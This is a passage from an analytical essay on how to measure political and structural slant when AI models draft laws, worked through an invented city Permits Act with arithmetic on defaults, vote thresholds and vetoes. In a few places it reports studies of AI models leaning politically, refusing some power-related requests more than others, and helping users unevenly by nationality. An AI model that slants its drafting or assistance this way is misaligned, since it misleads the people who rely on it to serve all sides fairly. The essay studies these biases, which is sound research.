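which they compare with a minimum of |1 − 2*c*/*K*|. With 7 votes out of 10, agreement is 0.53 and the minimum is 0.40. But both numbers come from the same vote count, and the first can never be lower than the second, so an excess over this minimum is weak evidence of a shared standard.

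If each professor independently chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time, two of them would agree by chance in 0.76² + 0.24² = 63.5% of cases. The professors actually agreed about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases and on doctrine, 68% on recalling cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Only the policy figure is well above what a general preference for Gemini would produce.

Using experts to judge slant is difficult because policy is where a shared standard is hardest to tell apart from shared values. Lawyers may value hearings, appeals and judicial review more than most people do. If so, a panel of lawyers could agree closely and all be wrong, just as grader models can. The professors were also unusual among their colleagues. Only 16 of the 60 invited took part, and 38% of them taught at the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of those invited.

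For the Permits Act, the researcher could recruit lawyers who normally act for developers and lawyers who normally act for objectors. They would still share a profession, but each group would be practised at spotting clauses that hurt its clients. A second panel, made up of residents, would help show which judgements are particular to lawyers.

George Mason University's Baroni Center (2025), which researches government contracting, had ChatGPT and Grok analyse the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's bill to overhaul how the US Defense Department buys equipment. The researchers prepared ten questions about each of the Act's 283 repeals and another 120 questions about its other recommendations. A panel that included a former general counsel of the Senate Armed Services Committee and current committee staff then assessed the results.

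This review was not blind, because the panel knew that AI had done the work. The panel also had no human analysis to compare it with. The models explained and assessed a bill that people had already written, so the exercise did not test AI drafting. Still, the panel's criticisms are useful. One member objected that the models drew on press releases, which are almost always one-sided in Washington, and suggested collecting material from supporters and opponents separately. The panel also caught a false statement that one part of the Act would increase scrutiny of mergers, which reviewers without the panel's expertise could easily have missed.

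George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* also raises the concern that staff who rely on AI will favour small adjustments over bold reform, because AI is good at refining what already exists. That would be a slant towards existing law, and the panel could not test for it without human work for comparison.

### What American readers perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public about slant directly. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The respondents saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names.

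*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI's models, at four times that of Google's models. Google's were on average indistinguishable from neutral. The Democrats' ratings are the more persuasive evidence, because the hostile media effect should have led them to see a tilt to the right.

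One answer from an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers perceived it as left-leaning. They perceived a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments from both sides, as neutral. Instructing models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant and made people, especially Republicans, more satisfied with the answers.

The study included no human writers, so it cannot estimate leakage. Hall also acknowledges that what people perceive as neutral may not be accurate, and that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

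The three researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that readers this time rated Grok as the most left-leaning, and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that readers had scored as unslanted. Hall also found that models' own ratings of political slant often differ from the public's. Salinas and colleagues, however, found that Llama 4 Maverick's judgments of quality matched those of the majority of professors about as often as the most representative professor's did. A model that can replace people in grading quality may therefore still need human reviewers to check its ratings of slant.

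### The highest equal approval

Reviewers from opposing sides can be asked whom a text favours or whether they approve of it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They argue that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people who disagree, so a neutral text earns as much approval as possible from each side while keeping the two levels equal. This definition turns equal approval, one of several possible baselines, into a formula.

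Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the two sides' approval of a text *y*, from 0 to 1. A text is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other text would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral text is then

*y*\* = the text on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

Here is how the formula would treat four invented drafts of the Permits Act.

| Draft | Approval, more building | Approval, less building | Gap | On the frontier |
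|---|---|---|---|---|
| For builders | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Compromise | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Bare minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| For neighbours | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 | Yes |

The bare-minimum draft has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer the compromise, so the compromise wins. Choosing only from the frontier prevents a draft that both sides dislike equally from counting as neutral, provided that someone has written one that both sides prefer. If the researcher had left the compromise out, the bare-minimum draft would have been on the frontier and won. In theory, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval if every possible text is available and approval changes smoothly between them, but in practice the result depends on which drafts people see.

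To test the idea, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they adapted ten Reddit posts into prompts, ranging from neutral questions to heated ones on either side. Five models answered every prompt in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a sentence on the trade-offs.

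Each of 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or how the researchers had prompted it. With seven rating questions per answer, that produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted them to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The averages for "I approve of this AI response" were:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
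|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Every model's default answer except Grok's got higher approval from the liberal side. The balanced answer came closest to the highest equal approval from both sides on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than three. Each side's approval was only 0.06 lower on average, or about 8%, for the balanced answer than for an answer on its own side. Fairness ratings were at most 2% lower. Approval was lower when the prompt was politically charged. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

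The averages hide large differences between issues. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income but conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so its average is even partly because these leans cancel out. Grok also reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, because other answers usually pleased both sides more. On abortion, the balanced answer reduced conservatives' approval by 26%. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin".

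Results for single issues are also less certain than the overall averages. Each type of answer received about 186 approval ratings per issue, or roughly 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, a side's average would have a standard error of about 0.03, so some of the narrower wins may be due to chance.

Grok's even score is hard to compare with Hall's finding that it was the most left-leaning model, because the two studies used different versions of Grok, different prompts and different questions for raters. People can recognise that an answer leans left and still approve of it, or see no lean and find it useless. Hall reports results by party, whereas Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue. Stray and colleagues found that views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general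 liberal–conservative divide, which favours grouping reviewers of the Permits Act by their views on building.

The small downside of balance may not carry over to law, because a balanced Act must divide its clauses between the sides. For example, it could give builders approval by default but make them prove that their buildings do no harm. Both sides might accept that bargain, or both might feel they had lost the clause they cared about most.

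Equal approval also requires someone to decide who the sides are. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing *k* positions so that, in a population of *n*, every like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people has a position that represents it. In a city of 90,000 with three positions, 30,000 tenants who want cheap housing would qualify as a third side, alongside developers and homeowners. Another objection is that treating unequal sides equally preserves the stronger side's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply, in part, that equal approval gives extra weight to small groups, which are often the weaker ones, but in housing the small group may be the developers, who may also be the stronger side.

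### Vague clauses and missed effects

A resident may like the Permits Act's promise of prompt decisions without realising that the board's silence counts as approval. Legal effects of this kind need a separate analysis, but the review can at least measure how often reviewers miss them by asking about a particular case, such as whether an applicant may build if the board has not decided by day 91.

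Another option is to explain the draft to reviewers. In a study of *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system that helps people interpret legislation, participants read a real bill about AI for three minutes unaided, explored it with an AI companion for nine, and then answered questions with the companion hidden. Reviewers of the Permits Act could rate it before and after a similar explanation. If approval among people who want less building fell from 60% to 35% once they understood the deadline clause, the original 60% mostly reflected what they had missed. An AI explainer could introduce its own slant, so an explanation agreed on by lawyers for both sides would be safer.

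Experts are less likely than residents to miss an effect, but both may approve of a vague clause. For example, if a draft requires the board to "give due weight to all interests", builders may approve because they expect the board to weigh the housing shortage heavily, and neighbours because they expect it to protect their gardens. The frontier doesn't reveal this problem, since the vague draft may well have the highest equal approval even though it leaves the decision to the board. Harrison reports that models told to be neutral often used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" in their answers. Those words do little harm in an answer, but in a statute they can leave a permit to the discretion of whoever sits on the board.

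Asking reviewers to predict how the clause would be applied would expose this. If 70% of reviewers who want more building expect the board to approve a six-storey block beside a row of gardens, and 65% of those who want less expect the board to refuse it, the two groups support the same clause because they read it in incompatible ways.

### Guessing the author

Reviewers may suspect that a text is AI-written even when the author's name is hidden. The graders in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* marked the exam scripts blind, but often commented that the style made them suspect AI. But *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several studies in which people did little better than chance at telling AI text from human text. In one of them, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

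A rough calculation shows how much such guesses could shift the scores. If a share *k* of readers recognise the author and the rest guess at random, the share of correct guesses is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. The lecturers averaged about 60%, which makes *k* about 0.2. If recognising the author affects a score as much as the Czech labels did, by nearly half a point, the average score shifts by about 0.1. With 80% of guesses correct, *k* would be 0.6 and the shift nearly 0.3, which could hide a small slant.

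Correcting for this by comparing only drafts that reviewers believed to be human could remove some of the slant that the researcher set out to measure. A reviewer may guess "AI" because a draft seems left-leaning and chatbots have that reputation, and the comparison would then leave that draft out.

A better approach separates style from substance before the review begins. The model can rewrite the lawyers' clauses in its own prose, and the lawyers can rewrite the model's clauses in theirs, while someone checks that the legal content stays the same. Reviewers then rate all four combinations of style and content. If they still rate the model's clauses as builder-friendly when the lawyers have reworded them, they are responding to the rules rather than the model's writing style.

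## Structural slant: who gains from defaults, thresholds and powers

*Structural slant* is slant in how a rule distributes powers, burdens and defaults, whatever values its text states. Rewording a clause changes its style but not who benefits from it. For example, a Permits Act whose preamble gives homes and gardens equal importance can still give one side most of what it wants, and readers may need to do some arithmetic to find out which side.

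### Silence and doubt

Suppose 100 people apply for permits in a year. The board decides 60 of the applications within 90 days and grants half of those. In total, 70 applicants succeed if the other 40 applications count as granted, and 30 succeed if they count as refused.

More generally, if the board decides *t* applications in time and grants a share *g* of them, the number of successful applicants is

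*gt* + (100 − *t*) if silence counts as approval,

*gt* if silence counts as refusal.

The difference is 100 − *t*, and *g* drops out. The default therefore matters more when the board is slow, however strict it is. Whoever pays for the board's staff controls its speed, so a mayor can leave posts unfilled to help builders where silence means approval, or to help neighbours where silence means refusal.

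This assumes that the board behaves the same way under both rules, which it may not. If the board knows that a building is approved whenever it misses the deadline, it may rush to refuse. If it hurriedly refused 30 of the 40 late applications, 40 applicants would succeed instead of 70.

The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) compares how US law treats drugs and chemicals. A company must prove a drug safe before selling it, whereas the government must prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. While the science is unsettled, the chemical can be sold but the drug can't. If the evidence about harm is unclear in 20 of the 60 cases that the board decides, the burden of proof determines the outcome of those 20.

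### Votes and appointments

Suppose each of the board's seven members votes Yes or No independently and with even odds. There are 128 equally likely combinations of votes. At least four members vote Yes in 64 of them, so a four-vote rule passes 50% of applications. At least five vote Yes in only 29, so a five-vote rule passes about 23%. The gap depends on how likely each member is to vote Yes.

| Chance that each member votes Yes | Passes with four votes | Passes with five votes |
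|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 60% | 71% | 42% |
| 80% | 97% | 85% |

The effect of the threshold also depends on how often the members vote together. If all seven always agree, the threshold makes no difference. If four always side with builders and three with neighbours, a proposal that builders support and neighbours oppose will always pass when it needs four votes and always fail when it needs five.

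When a law requires a fixed number of votes, absences can raise the share of present members who must agree. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the example of the European Parliament, where some votes need a majority of all members. When a third of the members are away, three-quarters of those present must agree. If the Permits Act requires "four votes" and two of the seven members are ill, four of the remaining five must vote Yes. If each member independently has an even chance of voting Yes, that happens 19% of the time, less often than at least five of the seven would vote Yes at a full meeting. A drafter who writes "a majority of the members present" avoids this, perhaps without having thought about it.

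The power to appoint the board can matter more than the threshold. If the mayor's appointees each vote Yes 60% of the time and the neighbourhood associations' appointees 40%, a four-vote rule passes 71% of applications when the mayor appoints the board and 29% when the associations do. But the same clause could favour the other side if the city elects a different mayor next year.

These provisions also interact. In the city whose board decides 60 applications in time, with even odds on each vote, the number of successful applicants is as follows.

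| | Silence approves | Silence refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes needed | 70 | 30 |
| Five votes needed | 54 | 14 |

Here the default accounts for 40 permits and the threshold for about 16. If the board decided 95 applications in time, the default would account for 5 and the threshold for 26. A score that counts each clause as one point wrongly treats the two as equally important in both cases.

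### Access, discretion and time

Other provisions determine who can use the Act, who can fill in its gaps and how long it lasts. Rules on standing, for example, determine who may take a case to court. If only applicants may appeal, every successful appeal helps someone build. When any resident may appeal, successful appeals can also block building, and a neighbour may gain even from a hopeless appeal because the delay costs the builder money.

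Definitions can exclude people as well. The council wants the board to hear "the people affected". A draft could define them as the owners of adjoining land, or also include tenants on the same street. The people who would live in the new flats are affected too, but nobody knows who they are yet, so they are unlikely to attend a hearing.

A clause that lets the board "impose such further conditions as it thinks fit" gives power to the board, and therefore to whoever appoints it. An expiry date helps people who prefer the earlier law, since they only have to block renewal for it to return. A clause that requires two-thirds of the council to approve amendments protects whichever side did better in the Act's first version.

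Omissions are easy to miss because there is nothing to read. The Act may give the board no staff, set no penalty for building without a permit, or require no reasons for a refusal. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a study of AI-generated contract clauses, lists weaknesses of this kind, such as safety commitments with no means of enforcement, and broad termination rights for one side with no period for the other to fix problems. The constitutions that Ricaud and Galushko collected had similar gaps, including guarantees of due process with no named adjudicator.

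### Why people fight over procedure

Political scientists have studied structural advantages for decades, mostly in rules that people wrote deliberately. One line of work starts from the discovery that majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three council members are choosing between towers, garden flats and no building on a site. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- towers, flats, nothing;
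- flats, nothing, towers;
- nothing, towers, flats.

Two of the three members prefer towers to flats, two prefer flats to building nothing, and two prefer building nothing to towers. If the council first votes between towers and flats and then puts the winner against building nothing, it builds nothing. If it starts with flats against building nothing, towers win in the end, and if it starts with towers against building nothing, flats win. A member who wants towers therefore has good reason to care about the order of voting.

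Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, concluded that a stable balance of tastes rarely, if ever, exists, and that political scientists should study institutions, which he called "congealed tastes". People who want an outcome come to want the rule that produces it. But an advantage written into a procedure may not last. Riker also called institutions "unstable constants". People who keep losing under one set of rules will try to change them, often successfully, according to a passage in *Egypt and social choice* (2011). Shepsle (2016) adds, with examples from the US Congress, that people sometimes break the rules.

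McCubbins, Noll and Weingast applied similar reasoning to government agencies in 1987. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, they hypothesized that elected politicians shape much of administrative law to keep control of policy. Politicians cannot watch every agency, so they require agencies to publish their plans and hear objections, and leave much of the monitoring to constituents and courts.

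Their 1989 sequel explains why politicians can't simply correct an agency afterwards. Suppose the council wants 50 of every 100 applications to succeed and the mayor wants 80. Both must agree to any change in the law. They settle on an Act they expect to produce 60, but the board approves 75. The council wants to return to 60, but the mayor prefers 75 and blocks the change. The board can approve any number between 50 and 80 without the two agreeing on a correction.

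Legislators can therefore best control the board when they write the Act. If they know exactly what they want, McCubbins and colleagues argue, they should write it into the law. If they don't, they can choose procedures that make the agency depend on information from the groups they favour, or that slow it down enough for those groups to alert legislators. The theory predicts that legislators will "stack the deck" for the constituents they favour. When a model adds such procedures unasked, it also favours some groups, but no elected coalition has chosen which ones.

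The prediction sometimes fails. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines how a US health agency handled public comments when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, changed how it paid doctors. The agency was more responsive to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit. A procedure can be open to the intended winners and still help others more, perhaps because people facing a loss try harder.

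### Vetoes and the status quo

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Policy generally becomes harder to change as the number of veto players rises and their views move further apart.

Suppose now that current law lets 30 of every 100 applications succeed. The council still wants 50 and the mayor 80, and each accepts any change that brings the number closer to what they want. The council will accept anything from 30 to 70, because 70 is no further from 50 than 30 is. The mayor will accept any increase. If the mayor makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the result is 70 (or just under, to give the council a reason to agree). If the council makes the proposal, the result is 50. The choice of who makes the proposal looks like a detail of council procedure, but it changes the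 result by 20 permits.

Giving a veto to a planning commissioner who wants 60 would change nothing, because the commissioner would accept everything that the council and mayor can agree on. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A neighbourhood association that wants 20 would use a veto to block every increase. Counting vetoes is therefore a poor measure of slant unless the researcher also knows what the veto holders want.

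The researcher also needs to know the existing law. The association's veto helps neighbours when current law allows 30 permits. If current law allowed 80, a builders' association could use an identical veto to keep it at 80. Tsebelis thinks it is obvious that whether people should like institutions that make change difficult depends on whether they like the status quo, but he is surprised at how often others ignore this.

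Amendment rules call for similar caution, because a constitution that is hard to amend may not protect people better than one that is easy to amend. In *Constitutions Unentrenched*, Versteeg and Zackin (2016) describe constitution-makers who write very specific texts and update them often to limit the discretion of the people who interpret and implement them. A rigid text with vague clauses may leave more power to judges than a detailed text that voters can easily change.

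### Rights without power

A list of rights can reveal little about who holds power. Law and Versteeg, whose index of constitutional provisions appeared earlier, also compared promises with practice. Their comparison, summarized in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of sham constitutions*, covers personal integrity, civil and political freedoms, and social and group rights. Countries that promise many rights and fail to uphold them score lowest. Sudan came last, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, despite its bad record.

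This measures how far a country falls short of the rights it promises, not how repressive it is. In a simplified version, a country that promises ten rights and upholds four has a shortfall of six, while one that promises three and upholds one has a shortfall of two. The second country scores better even though it upholds fewer rights.

*Three trends in constitutional rights protection* reports a negative correlation between the rights in constitutions and the rights people enjoy. Repressive governments may promise more rights to look respectable, so the correlation does not show that writing a right down does harm. But it does make a long bill of rights weak evidence that an AI-drafted constitution would protect anyone. A reader also has to find out who can enforce each right, and whether the government controls that person's job or budget.

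### Who writes the detail

In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), Sanders and Schneier argue that AI will shift power from the executive to the legislature. When a statute is vague, the agency that applies it decides the details. Legislators could keep those decisions for themselves by writing longer, more detailed laws. That takes expertise and staff, but AI makes it much easier.

They also give reasons why US legislators will want more of it. One study they cite found that significant laws passed under divided government between 1993 and 2014 were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government, presumably because Congress trusts a president from the other party less. In 2024 the Supreme Court also overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to interpret unclear statutes.

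Several things could weaken this forecast. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress often likes to be vague because that leaves the hard decisions to someone else. Agencies can use AI too, as the Transportation Department planned to do for its regulations. Legislators gain control from a detailed statute only if they choose the details, or at least understand them.

Suppose the council's brief produces a 40-page Permits Act that specifies staffing, fees, exemptions and the order of business at hearings. Formally, the council has taken these decisions away from the board. But if no council member read past page five, most of them came from the model. They may have been better left to the board, whose members could at least hear objections and change their minds. A draft can therefore be slanted whether it is short and leaves too much to the board or long and leaves it nothing to decide.

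### One draft, five tests

An invented draft on building approvals can show how the methods in earlier sections miss structural slant. Its preamble is balanced. Applicants must prove that their buildings will do no harm, the neighbourhood associations appoint the board, approval needs five votes, and any resident may appeal. Applications not decided within 90 days count as approved, and the draft gives the board no staff.

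Only one of the five contested clauses favours builders, so the draft scores 1, while the median resident is at 2. By that count the draft leans towards neighbours, but who gains in practice also depends on how many applications the board decides in time. Suppose the board has no staff, decides only 10 of 100 applications in time and approves 2 of them. The other 90 pass by default, so 92 applicants succeed, before any appeals. If the council later hires enough staff for the board to decide 95 in time, and each member is equally likely to vote for or against, only about 27 succeed.

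A questionnaire about taxes and tradition would not reveal this. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* argues that a model can be neutral on abstract quizzes and still give misleading advice on Romanian bills because it lacks the context. Here, lacking information about how slowly the city's board works would be enough to cause the same problem. Questions about procedure might reveal more, if a model's answers predicted what it drafts. A researcher could, for instance, check whether models that voted No on nearly every Swiss referendum also write higher voting thresholds.

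Text scaling would probably place the draft near the centre or on the neighbours' side, since most of its distinctive words concern harm, residents and objections. Because the method counts words, it would miss the lack of staff, which the draft doesn't mention. A grader model would have a better chance of noticing it if the researcher asked what happens to an application when the board does nothing, and supplied the number of applications the city receives.

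Coders who recorded only the draft's rights would produce a reassuring list, with a hearing, an appeal and a role for local associations. To find the problem, they would also have to record who pays for the board and what happens when it is late.

In a principal swap, the model might write the same deadline clause for builders and neighbours. The two drafts would look equally good on that point, even though the clause helps only the builders. Comparing them with drafts by each client's lawyers would reveal the slant, because the neighbours' lawyers would strike out the clause or insist on enough staff to meet the deadline.

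Blind reviewers might approve of the draft for the same reasons it scores well on rights. A lawyer who has represented objectors before a slow board would be more likely to notice the danger. Other reviewers could work it out if the researcher told them how many cases the board can handle and asked what happens on day 91.

### Counting the choices a model makes

A direct way to measure structural slant is to list the choices a brief leaves open, record how the model settles each one over many drafts, and compare the frequencies with those in human-written laws. If 41 of 50 drafts treat silence as approval and 20 of 50 comparable city laws do, the gap is 42 percentage points (82% − 40%). The standard error is about 9 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

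Ricaud and Galushko came close to this method when they counted how many clauses specify who may end an agent's existence. But an imaginary community of AI agents has no comparable body of human law from which to derive the expected frequencies.

Comparing the Permits Act with the 50 laws from other cities assumes that those cities resemble this one. Cities with fast boards may adopt approval by default because they rarely need it. The comparison also assumes that the 50 laws are independent evidence, but human drafters copy a great deal. *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution* (Law and Versteeg, 2012) cites a historian's finding that Argentina in 1853 and Brazil in 1891 took large sections of their constitutions word for word from the American one. If 15 of the 20 cities that approve by default copied the same model ordinance, the researcher has far fewer than 50 separate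 decisions to compare with.

Human law does not necessarily reflect what people want. *Unpopular Constitutionalism* (Versteeg) compared the constitutional rights of 90 countries with nearly half a million survey responses, and concluded that the common image of constitutions as expressions of the people's values does not match reality. A model that perfectly reproduced the frequencies in human law could therefore also reproduce its unfairness.

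The researcher should also check how clauses combine within each draft. Suppose half of a model's drafts favour builders on all five contested clauses and the other half favour them on none. Human laws might also favour builders on each clause half the time, but each law would favour them on some clauses and not others. The model would match human laws' rate on each clause, but none of its drafts would be a compromise.

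### Reversing who benefits

Another approach keeps the procedure and changes who gains from it. The researcher could write a second brief, for a Gardens Act, under which residents apply to a board of seven to protect a garden from being built on. The board, the 90-day deadline and the right of appeal stay the same, but the neighbours are the applicants and the builders are the objectors.

If the model treats silence as approval in both Acts, it favours applicants in general. If it does so only when builders apply, and treats silence as refusal when neighbours apply, it favours builders. Counting clauses in the Permits Act alone could not distinguish these explanations, since the model would write the same clause there in either case.

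The test assumes the two situations are otherwise alike, but they rarely are. A protected garden can lose its protection later, whereas a building is hard to remove, so a careful drafter might have good reason to choose different defaults. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many pairs of briefs, including some where builders want the reversible decision.

The closest recent experiment measured refusals instead of drafted rules. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with gaining power, taking it from someone or both. It also included 192 control requests that shift no power but that models tend to refuse. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take another party's power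 for oneself. In the last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

Next, the researchers gave the user and the other party nationalities and then swapped them. Models were more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse, but they slightly favoured Americans when nobody lost power. Chinese and US models leaned the same way, and neither showed detectable bias on the control requests. Swapping nationalities can therefore reveal a preference that you would not predict from the developer's nationality.

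When Martorell and colleagues pitted the US and its allies against China and its allies, raw refusal rates differed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. They also looked only at requests where swapping the nationalities changed the verdict. In an invented example, a model changes its verdict on 30 of 576 requests, 20 in one direction and 10 in the other. The measure is (20 − 10)/30 = 0.33, a clear lean among the changed verdicts, although the refusal rate moves by only 10/576 = 1.7 points. The same approach would suit drafts, since a model may write most clauses identically for both sides and lean only in the few that change.

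The experiment would miss much of what matters in drafting. The judge, another language model, counted a response as a refusal only if nothing useful remained, so a model that helped one side fully and the other only partly would appear to treat them equally. A version for statutes would have to compare the clauses themselves. The researchers also sent each request only once per model and switched off the models' reasoning.

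### Simulating outcomes

The arithmetic in this section is a very simple simulation. A fuller one would run thousands of invented applications through each draft and count who succeeds, using estimates of how fast the board works, how its members vote and how often people appeal. This would measure every clause on the same scale, so nobody would have to decide in advance whether a voting threshold counts as much as a default.

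The estimates can decide the result, though. Take two drafts, one where silence approves and a permit needs five votes, and another where silence refuses and a permit needs four. With even odds on each vote, the numbers of successful applicants are:

| Applications decided in time | Silence approves, five votes | Silence refuses, four votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 30 |
| 79 | 39 | 40 |
| 95 | 27 | 48 |

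The first draft favours builders more when the city is slow. The researcher should therefore run the simulation over the whole plausible range of board speeds and report where the ranking of the drafts changes. If the board's speed could be above or below 79, nobody can yet say which draft favours builders more.

People also adapt to rules, as the board did when it rushed its refusals. Sanders and Schneier imagine that AI could one day simulate a new law and its side effects, and language models could play the officials, builders and neighbours. But in some of Ricaud and Galushko's sessions, the model told to act as an authoritarian cooperated with everyone. If simulated builders are equally cooperative, they will not exploit a loophole that real builders would quickly find. A simulation could also miss what happened in the Medicare case, where the people who made the most of the procedure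 were not its intended beneficiaries. Before trusting a simulation, researchers should check whether it can reproduce the results of an existing permit law.

### Asking the people who would lose

A cheaper method is to ask people who would lose from the draft to find the provisions that hurt them. Lawyers for builders and lawyers for neighbours would receive the same text, along with the facts about the board's staff and workload. They have a strong incentive to read the definitions and the deadline clause, and they may know about local practices that no simulation includes.

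The lawyers on each side also have an incentive to complain about everything. The researcher can limit each side to three changes and ask it to rank them. If the neighbours rank a change to the deadline clause first and the builders rank a fee adjustment first, the draft probably leans towards builders. Running the proposed changes through the simulation would show how much each one affects the number of permits. If a change has almost no effect in the simulation but the lawyers rank it first, either the lawyers are mistaken or the simulation has left something out.

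This method works best when the people who stand to lose already exist, know that they will lose and can afford a lawyer. The future tenants of unbuilt flats meet none of these conditions. McCubbins and colleagues point out that an agency with money to support poorly organised groups depends less on well-organised ones. A researcher could likewise pay someone to represent absent groups, but would first have to identify those groups, and might overlook the same people the drafter did.

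### Habit and intent

A drafter can produce structural slant unintentionally by copying the most familiar legal form. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested for a habit of this sort by giving seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed US institutions in 74.5% of their responses to English prompts and Chinese institutions in 53.3% of their responses to Chinese ones. All seven leaned in the same direction, whether their developer was American or Chinese.

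These were answers about existing rules, not drafts of new ones. Without the instruction to give a single answer, responses to English prompts often stayed general or compared several countries. But a statute has to settle on one rule, so drafting is more like the single-answer condition, where the habit was strongest. A council in Kenya or India that writes its brief in English might get American appeal rights or an American burden of proof, along with any advantages those give property owners.

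The researcher can test whether the model copied the slant from existing laws by changing the precedents. If the slant disappears when the brief names the country or attaches three local permit laws, it was probably a legal habit that a better brief can correct. If the model keeps changing the attached rules in favour of builders, whether they are applicants or objectors, copying is a less convincing explanation, though the neighbours would lose the same permits in either case.
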